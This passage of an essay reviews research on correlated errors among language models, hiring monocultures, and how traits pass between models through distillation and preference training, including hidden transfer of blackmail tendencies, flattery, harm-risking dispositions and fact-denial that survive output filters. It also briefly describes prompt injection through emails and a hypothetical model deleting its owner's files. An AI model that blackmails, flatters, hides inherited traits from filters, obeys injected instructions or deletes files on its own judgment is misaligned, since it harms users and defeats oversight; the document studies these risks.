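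Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, also allowed for tempting answers. They used other models' mistakes to estimate how often wrong answers to each question would coincide anyway, then examined which pairs, out of 38 models, shared more errors than that. They measured how alike two models were by running their answers to unrelated, open-ended requests through a compression program, which shrinks two texts more if they have patterns in common. Pairs with fewer common patterns shared somewhat fewer errors on all ten groups of tests. Once the researchers had accounted for this, differences in what the answers meant did not predict fewer shared errors. So two systems may give quite different answers to open questions and still be poor checks on each other.

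A formula shows how much shared errors weaken such a check. Suppose two systems each get a proportion p of cases wrong, and their errors have a correlation of r, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the systems always fail together. Count an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0. The chance that both are wrong is the average of the two counts multiplied together. That equals the product of their separate averages, p × p, plus their covariance, which is r multiplied by both standard deviations. Each standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p), so

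P(both wrong) = p² + r·p(1 − p).

If two AI systems each make errors on 10% of loan applications, the first makes 100 errors in a thousand applications. The second misses 10 of those errors if the two systems' errors are uncorrelated, 64 if the correlation is 0.6, and all 100 if it is 1. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured average correlations of 0.38 and 0.46 among 15 current models on two sets of questions. At those levels, the second system would miss 44 to 51 of the 100 errors.

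Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that choosing the second system from another company gives little protection against shared errors. They had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and read the judgements from the models' internal activity. The correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 8.9 per cent across families and 9.8 per cent within them, and a different method of reading the judgements made it slightly higher across families. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent between individual pairs, so there was much more to gain from choosing accurate models than from choosing unrelated ones.

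Adding more models also adds little independent judgement when they tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula, nine such models carry only as much information as about 2.2 independent ones (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)). The equivalent figure for people was between four and six. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, and many of the sentences are ambiguous, so the correlation may partly reflect shared interpretations rather than shared mistakes. But people judged the same sentences more independently.

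Chen also gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All the models failed on the same 17 problems, or about 5 per cent, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2 per cent. Seventeen is a small number, and mistakes in the answer key would produce the same result. But if every model really is wrong on a problem, no vote among them can produce the right answer.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three labs' models on 568 forecasting questions. This figure deserves less weight than its size suggests, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who independently answered "about 50 per cent" to every question would both have errors of about −0.5 when the event happened and +0.5 when it didn't,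 so the correlation between their errors would be close to 1.

### When a better tool gives worse results

A monoculture, in which many people or institutions rely on the same system, can do harm even if that system is more accurate than what it replaced. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) with a model of firms hiring from the same pool of applicants.

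A made-up case shows how it can happen. Two firms will each hire one of three applicants, two of them strong and one weak. Each firm has a reviewer who ranks the weak applicant first 20 per cent of the time, second 40 per cent and last 40 per cent. A program on the market ranks her first only 5 per cent of the time, second 50 per cent and last 45 per cent. The program is therefore less likely than a reviewer to rank her first, and less likely to rank her in the top two. The firms choose in random order.

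If both firms use the program, they work from the same list. One hires the first name and the other hires the second, so they hire the weak applicant whenever the program ranks her in the top two, which happens 55 per cent of the time. If each firm uses its own reviewer, the firm that chooses first hires her 20 per cent of the time. In the other 80 per cent of cases, the second firm chooses between her and one strong applicant. Its reviewer ranks her first 20 per cent of the time and second 40 per cent of the time, and in half of those second-place rankings the remaining strong applicant is below her. The reviewer therefore prefers her 40 per cent of the time, which adds 32 percentage points (0.8 × 0.4) for a total of 52 per cent. The firms do slightly worse with the better tool because the second firm no longer gets an independent opinion.

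Neither firm gains by giving up the program. When its rival uses the program, a firm hires the weak applicant 27.5 per cent of the time if it also uses the program and 29 per cent of the time if it uses its own reviewer. The paradox has limits, because a program that nearly always ranked the weak applicant last would beat the reviewers even if everyone used it.

Kim and colleagues tested the theory in simulated job markets, using real CVs and job descriptions and treating human ratings as the standard. Among the arrangements that used AI, firms did worst when they all used the same model, as the theory predicts. They did best when they used the newest models from several companies, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random. Accuracy mattered more than variety in this case, so an owner who trains a distinctive but less accurate model could leave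 everyone worse off.

When all firms used a single model, applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better on average, because every firm ranked the same applicants highly and those applicants could choose. But every firm also ranked the same applicants low, which left them no alternative. In another simulation, each of twenty firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would have had no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent had none, and if all twenty had used the same model, 75 per cent would have had none. Some applicants are a poor fit for any firm, so not all of these rejections are unfair, but the simulation shows that being able to apply to twenty employers can give applicants little protection.

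### Whether people become more alike

AI may also make its users more alike. For *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the assisted stories as more creative, but those stories resembled each other more than the unassisted ones did. The incentives were much like those of the two firms, because each writer had a reason to accept help that made the collection as a whole less varied.

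Vishakh Padmakumar and He He investigated the cause in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024). Their participants wrote argumentative essays alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human preferences. Only InstructGPT made the essays more alike. The effect came mainly from the text the model supplied, while the text people wrote themselves stayed about as varied as before. This fits the earlier point that training on human preferences narrows a model's output. Both experiments used models that are now old, and neither made the comparison needed to assess decentralised alignment, between writers who share one assistant and writers who use many different ones.

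An assistant can also influence opinions. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set by the researchers to favour one side. These people argued for that side more often, and their answers to a later survey also leaned towards it. The experiment shows that whoever sets an assistant's values can influence its users' opinions, which would apply to a credit union as much as to OpenAI. It doesn't show that commercial assistants are pushing everyone in the same direction, because the researchers chose the slant.

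Spiro looked for AI's influence on people outside the laboratory, using 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched. The forecasts moved towards what AI models would have predicted, but they also moved towards what really happened. Once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. This is only weak evidence that AI has no influence, because the study had about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The site's forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so had little reason to copy them.

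### Shared suppliers

Very many people depend on a few companies. Laukkonen and colleagues report that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month and that Google's AI search summaries reach more than two billion. The first figure doesn't show how users are split between companies, but the second is for Google alone. A company with that many users can affect all of them at once by withdrawing a model or revising its specification, however much its answers vary from person to person.

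Whether two models come from the same company has little effect on how often they make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that, other things being equal, two models from the same company were more likely to choose the same wrong answer by about 2 percentage points on one test and 7 on the other, where the average rates of doing so were 60 and 42 per cent. The causes of the overlap in errors are still uncertain. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may use overlapping data or train on text that other models wrote.

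More owners would make people less dependent on any one company's decisions. It is much less certain that the owners' systems would make different mistakes, especially if most started from the same few base models.

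## How a model's character passes to the next generation

One possible reason AI systems resemble each other is that they learn from each other. Thinking Machines argues in its third premise that traits pass down a lab's line of models because each model is "raised on its parent's outputs and judged by its parent's tastes".

Over several generations, a trait might fade, stay at about the same strength, or grow. If traits fade, the essay's premise is false. If they stay the same, a lab's early choices and accidents last for years. If they grow, a slight tendency to flatter could become overwhelming, and breaking up the loop would be much more urgent. The essay claims only that traits carry over, though readers familiar with how microphone feedback builds may expect them to grow.

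### Four routes

The most direct route is supervised fine-tuning, in which a new model, the student, learns to predict answers that an existing model, the teacher, wrote. The student learns any pattern that helps it predict those answers, so it can pick up pet phrases, a habit of agreeing or a tendency to recommend caution along with the content. The developer can filter out bad answers before training, but only those with faults that somebody thought to look for.

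A teacher can also pass on its preferences by acting as the judge in preference training, where the student never reads the teacher's writing. If the teacher gives slightly higher scores to answers that open with a compliment, the student will open with compliments more often, even if no instruction mentions them.

A model's character also passes on more slowly through web text. People publish what models write, and developers collect it with other text to pretrain later models. This happens without anyone having to plan it, and it is hard to stop. *The Lock-In Hypothesis* (Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that readers also pick up a model's beliefs and repeat them in their own writing, which is then used to train the next model.

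Finally, one lab can distil another lab's model. The method is the same as when a lab distils its own model, but the student usually starts from a different base model, which greatly weakens some kinds of transfer.

### OpenAI's goblins

The best documented case in widely used models appears in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traces how several of the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures for no good reason.

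After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the model mentioning goblins asked for the word to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. These increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and usage records showed that they clustered in responses from Nerdy, a preset personality that ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt asked for playful language and enthusiasm for science. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses did.

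The prompt included an instruction to be playful, though, and didn't mention goblins. To teach the model this personality, OpenAI had used a score that rewarded suitably nerdy answers. The company compared answers to the same problems with and without the creature words, and found that answers with them tended to score higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it examined. Some playful answers mentioned goblins, and training unintentionally rewarded the goblins along with the playfulness.

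OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt. Those answers still mentioned goblins far less often, because they had started from a lower level, but the habit was now in weights that every user shared.

The habit of mentioning creatures then passed to the next model, GPT-5.5. Answers that a model produces during reward training can become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's examples found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often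 than GPT-5.4 had without Nerdy. OpenAI eventually added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, telling the model not to mention them.

This is good evidence that a trait can spread beyond the setting that produced it and turn up in a later model, but weaker evidence that the later model inherited it. OpenAI didn't train a second GPT-5.5 without the creature examples, and the faulty reward may have acted on GPT-5.5 directly before anyone removed it. The rise over several releases could therefore have come from the same reward affecting each model separately.

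The case also shows that a lab can interrupt the loop once it notices a trait. But mentioning goblins is about the easiest trait to notice, because anyone can search for the word. A slight lean towards caution in advice about loans couldn't be found that way, and users would have less reason to complain.

### Chains of models

A controlled experiment that plants a trait once and then tracks it can separate inheritance from a cause that recurs in each generation. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, did this with seven traits: a mystical, gushing tone they called bliss, superstitious optimism, flattery, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, reckless financial advice, and pessimism about shares in the chip company NVIDIA. Thinking Machines contributed research credits to the work.

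For each chain, the researchers fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples that showed one trait. This model then answered open-ended requests for advice about work, health and everyday decisions. Its answers became the training data for the next model, whose answers trained the one after that. Each new model started as a copy of the original model before fine-tuning, so the trait could pass only through the text. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored how strongly each generation's answers to 12 questions showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100.

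Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score at the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above that of the seeded model. If s(M) is a model's score, the condition is

max over j ≥ 4 of [s(Mⱼ) − s(M_seed)] ≥ 15.

A single high score late in the chain is enough to meet it, so if anything the definition finds too much growth.

Even so, most traits held steady or faded. Given enough data, bliss lasted for at least 20 cycles at roughly its original strength. Optimism grew when the researchers used 24 seed examples and passed on 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it nearly disappeared by the sixth cycle. They also repeated several chains in which a trait had grown, changing only the random choices in sampling and training. The trait grew again in 43 of the 170 repeats that kept the same seeded model, but in only one of the 170 that retrained the seeded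 model too.

As a trait grew, it also tended to ruin the model. One optimistic chain scored near the maximum with answers made almost entirely of lucky emojis. A lab would notice that before releasing the model. Flattery was the exception, because some amplified models stayed fluent while praising people for stopping their medication or maxing out every credit card.

To imitate the web route, Roe and colleagues had models continue neutral opening lines, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition, and trained the next generation on the resulting documents. Only 12 of 270 chains amplified. This is only limited reassurance, because the experiments were many orders of magnitude smaller than real pretraining and trained each generation only on its parent's documents, whereas the web mixes a model's writing with that of people and other models.

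An older model behaved differently. According to Roe and colleagues, Ze Wang and colleagues found in *Bias Amplification* (2025) that a political bias grew when they repeatedly trained GPT-2 on political documents it had written itself. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, while Roe and colleagues used models with up to 70 billion weights. The studies also measured different traits, so the newer one doesn't refute the older. But growth that depends on two extra seed examples is unlikely to be a general effect of training a model on its own text.

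### When preference training makes a trait grow

Traits did grow reliably in one arrangement, which used a method called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, without first building a separate scoring program. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

L = −(1/N) Σ log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] ).

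Here x is the request, y⁺ the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, and N the number of pairs. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model, which in these experiments is a copy of the model made at the start of the cycle. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how far the model must move from the frozen copy to satisfy the training. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely than the frozen copy to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the rejected one.

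The loss depends only on how the model has changed since the copy was made. At the start the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ is 0.5 and each pair contributes a loss of 0.69, however flattering or gloomy the model already is. The frozen copy restrains the model's movement because each pair pushes the weights in proportion to 1 − σ, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model moves away from the copy. With β at 0.1, for example, 1 − σ falls to 0.12 by the time the difference in square brackets reaches 20.

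Roe and colleagues took the preferred answers from the latest model in the chain and the rejected ones from the original. They continued training the latest model's weights and also used it as the new frozen copy. Replacing the frozen copy at every cycle restored the training pressure to full strength. Bliss and optimism rose strongly, in some chains to an extreme. Contempt for humanity rose moderately, and reckless advice hardly increased. Most of the models still wrote coherently, although their sentences became much shorter.

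When the researchers restarted each cycle from the original model, the growth almost entirely disappeared. An example shows why. Suppose the original model shows the trait in 5 per cent of answers, which is odds of 1 to 19, and each cycle of training doubles the odds of the model it starts from. If each cycle continues from the latest weights, the odds after five cycles are 32 to 19, so the trait appears in 63 per cent of answers. If each cycle restarts from the original model, the odds are 2 to 19 after every cycle, so the trait appears in only 9.5 per cent.

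Real training doesn't quite follow this pattern, because a parent with a stronger trait supplies pairs that differ more, and these can push a fresh copy further. That may explain the one exception, in which the trait rose until the second cycle and then stopped rising. In that case, the researchers used a large dataset for each cycle and never lowered the learning rate (the size of each training step).

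Continuing from the previous weights wasn't enough by itself to amplify a trait reliably. A model that kept training on its own documents showed no amplification, and for hopelessness, supervised chains behaved much the same whether they continued from the previous weights or restarted. Traits grew reliably when the researchers combined continued weights with a consistent preference, always treating the newest model's answers as better. The researchers imposed that preference themselves, and real users might tire of flattery well before it reached 100. Yi Ren and colleagues had earlier argued from a mathematical model, in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), that repeated learning amplifies biases a model already has. Their experiment also used preference training, with a bias towards longer answers.

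A lab that starts each flagship from a newly pretrained base model restarts the chain, even if the old flagship writes the training examples and judges the new model's answers. On this evidence, the old flagship's traits would more likely persist than grow. The risk of growth is greater if a lab keeps updating the same weights to please its users. In its account of the goblins, OpenAI doesn't say which of these it did between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5.

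The result is also awkward for Thinking Machines, which wants owners to "keep adapting the models as their knowledge evolves". Suppose a credit union trains its assistant every month on the answers members liked best, starting each time from last month's weights. If members slightly prefer to hear that they can afford the loan, the assistant may become a little more encouraging each month. The credit union could probably prevent this by occasionally going back to the original open-weight model and retraining it on everything collected so far.

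### Traits in lists of numbers

A model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to it, so filtering out text that displays the trait does not reliably prevent inheritance. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud and colleagues, demonstrated this with a teacher model instructed to love owls. The researchers had the teacher continue lists of numbers, discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format, and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the owl, though it had never seen the instruction.

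A short calculation helps explain this when the teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose training has shifted the teacher's weights by a small amount d. The teacher's output on any input then changes by about Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student trained to match the new output, with squared error as its loss, shifts its weights in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of this direction with d is dᵀJᵀJd, which equals the squared length of Jd. It can't be negative, so the shift doesn't take the student away from the teacher.

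Whatever the input, a small step of imitation can't move the student away from the teacher and will usually move it closer. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds. We also can't tell from the argument how strong the effect will be in ordinary training, which takes many steps.

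Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, concluded that subliminal learning was fragile. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing power by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. A setting called the rank controls the add-on's size. The effect was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. The figure before training was 8.9 per cent.

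Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) overturned the claim about LoRA in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every size of add-on, although small add-ons need a higher one. With a suitable rate for each size, the smallest add-ons transferred the trait best. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly when there were 500,000 lists, but not when a small set was repeated many times. Labs that train on large amounts of model-written text therefore can't assume the effect will stay weak.

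A trait passed on through numbers can also survive several generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a liking for owls down a line of ten students, each a fresh copy of the same base model trained only on its predecessor's numbers. Owls appeared in all of the original teachers' answers to questions about animals, 55.6 per cent of the first students' answers and 21.1 per cent of the tenth students'. The untrained model mentioned them in none of its 300 answers. The researchers chose two of their three lines because those teachers produced plenty of usable data, so other lines might lose the trait faster. But the result is consistent with the chains trained on ordinary answers, in which traits lasted or faded and seldom grew.

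When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth students' output never mentioned owls. But their internal activity still differed from the untrained model's in the direction of the teachers with the owl preference. When the researchers added this difference to the untrained model's activity, owls began to appear in its output. A lab that tested such a student without the usual system prompt would wrongly conclude that the trait was gone.

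This transfer depends heavily on the teacher and student sharing a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that none of three animal preferences transferred in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, an open model from a different developer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether skill at counting letters would transfer through a teacher's answers to ordinary requests. A student built on the same base model improved by about 17 percentage points, and by 32.5 in a variant of the experiment. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron reached 9.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 9.3 per cent for a similar student whose teacher lacked the skill.

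Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between different base models, though much less than when teacher and student shared one. They trained thousands of students under many settings and compared each with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97 per cent of students preferred the teacher's animal more than any control did, and among those students the typical rise in its probability was 35.3 percentage points. Between models with different architectures, 14 per cent of students exceeded every control, and the typical rise among them was 2.5 points.

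Traits may pass between models more easily when the teacher judges text the student has written. When Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text and learn from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The text didn't mention bears, but the teacher's probabilities covered every word in the vocabulary, including "bear". In a related test between two sizes of the same model family, almost nothing passed from the smaller to the larger once the researchers left animal names out of the calculation. The preference therefore seems to pass more through the probabilities the teacher gives to animal names than through a hidden signal.

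### From one lab's model to another's

Ordinary answers contain much more information than lists of numbers, and student models readily pick up an unrelated teacher model's manner from them. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that students reproduce their teachers' typical sentence patterns, which can help investigators identify a student's teacher. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) examined SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model trained on records of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work. The student had learned Claude's full range of actions but spread its choices among them less widely. A way of working had passed from one developer's model to another's, though neither finding concerns values.

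The best evidence on values comes from *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026). The researchers trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the original to risk harm to people in pursuit of a business goal, and one less willing. Both versions then answered thousands of science and reasoning questions. The researchers kept the questions that every version could get right and trained smaller models only on the correct answers. In tests that set a business goal against a risk to people, one of these smaller models, IBM's Granite, avoided the harm in 51.5 per cent of cases if it had learned from the more cautious version, and in 28.1 per cent if it had learned from the less cautious one.

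Part of the signal was in the roughly 2 per cent of words and word-pieces where the two teachers would have continued differently. When Tang and Yen left those points out of the training, the gap between the two Granite students shrank from 23.5 percentage points to 9.5. The teachers also passed on their dispositions when Granite wrote its own answers and they only scored them. Granite then avoided harm in 42.5 per cent of cases with the cautious judge and 33.4 per cent with the other.

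Transfer was weaker when the teacher was a model from the French company Mistral, and Granite then showed hardly any difference. The students also didn't differ consistently in how often they refused harmful requests. So a student can inherit one part of a teacher's attitude to harm but not another.

Tang and Yen built their teachers to differ, whereas Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, studied traits that released models already had. Google's Gemma 3 expresses distress when users repeatedly tell it that it is wrong. A Qwen base model trained on Gemma's answers did the same, though more mildly, even after Conmy had removed every answer in which a judge detected negative emotion.

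He also used a Qwen model that denies or evades facts about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs. A small Llama model from Meta denied about 1 per cent of the documented facts in the test before training on the Qwen model's answers, and about 35 per cent afterwards. A filter had already removed the 4 examples in 20,000 that it recognised as sensitive for China. Conmy notes that more general political answers left in the data may be responsible, so the signal may not be very well hidden.

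Whether a third trait, a tendency to blackmail, passed on depended on the student model. In a staged test, an AI system learns of an executive's affair and can use it for blackmail. Gemma 4 does so almost every time. Training on Gemma's answers raised the rate in Nvidia's Nemotron from about 5 per cent to 26 per cent, but the rate in the Qwen base model stayed at 0 to 1 per cent.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal and preliminary report, describes the experiment closest to a lab's own practice. The team fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 requests, using answers from different teacher models. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, Flash tended to doubt that the year was 2026 and to choose blackmail in a staged test. When other developers' models answered the same requests, these traits largely disappeared. The two Gemini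 models started from different weights, so the traits can't have depended on a shared starting point. A third trait, negative emotion, hardly depended on the teacher.

Google DeepMind then looked for the requests that mattered for each trait. For doubts about the date, these were the roughly 7 per cent whose answers mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 5 per cent that involved role-play. Removing those requests made almost no difference, because the trait still passed on through the other answers. Having another model answer those requests got rid of the trait. Conmy found something similar with censorship. When he added 660 questions about China with honest answers from a different teacher, the rate of denial fell to about 5 per cent.

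This is an important qualification to the third premise. A lab can use a fairly small number of answers from elsewhere to correct a trait that its last model passed on. But it first has to know that the trait exists and which requests bring it out. The link between role-play and blackmail, for example, was not obvious in advance.

### Habits and values

Much of this evidence concerns traits that matter little to the argument for fairness. A model that mentions goblins too often may give the same advice about a wedding loan as one that never mentions them. The owl experiments are similarly limited because, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out, they can't distinguish a student that has acquired the teacher's preference from one that has acquired only the concept. A model more inclined to produce the word "owl" will also produce it when asked for its favourite animal.

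The results on harm and censorship are more informative, because they measure what a model chooses when two aims conflict, or whether it will deny a fact. The students were fairly small, and in the harm experiments researchers had deliberately altered the teachers. Still, the results make it plausible that some of the values of a lab's flagship model pass to its successor without anybody deciding that they should. Thinking Machines is right that models inherit traits, but its statement that each generation inherits the traits of the last is too sweeping. Only some traits pass on, and the choice of teacher makes a large difference.

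The same evidence shows that a model's answers can pass its traits to models trained outside the lab that built it. Suppose the credit union's counsellors write 300 answers and ask a commercial model to produce 3,000 more in the same style. The credit union will own the weights trained on these answers, but they may carry some of the commercial model's attitudes to debt, including ones that appear in none of the 3,000 answers. To avoid this, the credit union would need to control who writes and judges its training data, as well as who holds the weights.

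The essay pictures AIs "disagreeing, competing, and learning from each other", but AIs that learn from each other may also accumulate errors or become more alike. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) analysed many models training on each other's outputs. They proved that errors stay under control over any number of training rounds if every model receives information from a reliable source such as natural data, directly or through other models. They also cite an earlier analysis of a simple statistical method, which suggests that when every model learns from all the others, the models improve but become more alike.

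These results concern accuracy in simplified settings and may not apply to character. If they do, AIs that learn mainly from each other will gradually lose the differences that lead them to disagree. An owner who wants a distinctive system would have to keep supplying it with text and judgements from their own people.

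## How far an owner can change a model's values

An owner's text and judgements are worth supplying only if they change the model. Thinking Machines' fourth premise is that a prompt can't change a model deeply enough, so owners have to change the weights. Even if that is right, fine-tuning may leave much of the base model's character in place.

### Why a prompt might not be enough

Gwern Branwen's *Guardian Angels* (2026) makes the fullest case against relying on prompts. Branwen proposes that people should have AI models trained to share their values, and argues that a prompt teaches a model very little. The model learns to handle an enormous range of problems during pretraining, then uses the prompt as evidence of which one it is facing. Examples in a prompt can therefore help even when they are wrong, because they still show what kind of task it is. But if training never covered anything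 like what the owner wants, adding more examples will do little or nothing. In Branwen's experience, a chatbot can't write like him even with 100,000 tokens of his prose in its prompt.

That experience doesn't quite support the argument. Branwen also reports that GPT-3 understood him better in 2020 than the far more capable GPT-5.5 Pro does in 2026. GPT-3 also had fixed weights and worked from a prompt, but it was a base model, not trained as an assistant. The comparison suggests that assistant training gets in the way, as Branwen also believes, rather than that prompts are weak. He has also had much better results in fiction from long prompts that make a model brainstorm, criticise its draft and revise. He acknowledges that models often make better use of a document in the prompt than of the same document in their fine-tuning data.

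He also complains that corrections don't last. Suppose a counsellor at the credit union spends an hour explaining to the assistant why a funeral isn't discretionary spending. The next conversation starts from the same weights, so the correction is lost. She can add it to the standing instructions, but every addition takes up space and may have side effects elsewhere. Thirty corrections would probably fit on two pages and cause little trouble, but a thousand would be much harder to manage.

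Branwen's last argument is about security. A model that takes on whatever role its prompt describes can also take on one described by an attacker, for example in an email it reads for a user. Developers try to prevent this by training models to rank instructions by their source, as OpenAI does with its chain of command. Branwen thinks that each such fix mostly leads attackers to switch methods, and that a general solution is hardly closer than in 2021.

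Prompts can be too weak to change a model in the way its owner wants and still be strong enough to hijack it. An attacker usually needs only something the model can already do, such as forwarding a file, while an owner may want a kind of judgement that the model has never learned.

### A model trained to imitate one person

Branwen's alternative, which he calls a guardian angel, is a model that continually learns to imitate a single person. It starts from a model pretrained for variety and trains on that person's emails, chat logs and notes until it can predict what they would write. It then keeps training on each new entry in a log of their work, a technique called dynamic evaluation. Mixing in a little old data, perhaps 5 per cent, keeps it from losing its other skills.

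When the model is uncertain what its owner would want, it asks her and then trains on her answer so that it doesn't have to ask again. One way to detect uncertainty is to run several separately trained copies and see whether they disagree. Branwen expects the questions to become rarer and harder, until the owner answers only a few each day. He planned to try the idea on himself in the summer of 2026, using a model with fewer than 100 billion weights and about a gigabyte of his own text.

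He speculates that such a model would be much harder to hijack because, like a person, it would treat a hostile email as something a stranger wrote. It would have no more reason than its owner to send her passwords to Russia. That may help against crude attacks, but the model still has to act on her typed requests. An attacker who imitates her style and asks for something she might want could succeed for the same reason phishing works on people.

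A guardian angel would be the purest form of decentralised alignment, since the owner is also the user and the model does not have to average different people's values. But readers of the essay have pointed out that one person's values can conflict too. If a woman is addicted to sports betting, it is unclear whether her model should find her better odds or help her stop. Someone with doubts about a marriage may want help to stay in it one month and help to leave it the next. Branwen suggests that the model ask the owner, but then the result depends on when it asks.

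Another reader, who had tried fine-tuning models to match their own behaviour, found the results heavily biased and saw no way to separate matching a person's wishes from flattering them. Flattery sometimes grew in the chains of fine-tuned models, which gives this worry some support. Accurate prediction can also lead a model to do things its owner would hate. A model that correctly predicts its owner will never finish a project might delete the files to save space, even though she would want to keep them.

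There are two practical objections: ordinary computers can't run the best open-weight models, and a personal model that fell behind the leading labs' models would have to defend its owner against much more capable systems. Branwen accepts the first objection and would use encrypted cloud servers, preferably run by a start-up, but would then still depend on a supplier.

### How LoRA changes a model

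Most owners who fine-tune will do it occasionally, and many will use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the add-on method that Edward Hu and colleagues devised. A model stores most of its weights in large tables called matrices. Each matrix W turns one list of numbers into another as the model processes text. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 weights, and full fine-tuning can adjust all of them. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

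W' = W + BA.

At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W. The owner trains only the 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers in B and A, about 0.8 per cent as many as W contains. B normally starts as all zeros, so the model behaves as before until training begins.

The saving limits what the add-on can do. Matrix A reduces each list of 4,096 numbers to 16, and matrix B builds a correction from those 16. At this point in the model, the add-on can therefore respond to only 16 features of the input and push the output in only 16 independent directions. Training determines both the features and the directions.

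This is less limiting than it sounds. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses a request. Branwen, who cites research by Thinking Machines, accepts that LoRA does roughly as well as full fine-tuning at first. He expects it to fall behind eventually because a guardian angel would learn from billions of tokens, far more than the few thousand answers from the credit union's counsellors contain.

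Small add-ons also make separate ownership cheaper. The add-on in this example is 1/128 the size of the matrix it modifies, so a hosting company can keep one copy of the base model and apply a different add-on for each customer.

### Trained characters against prompted ones

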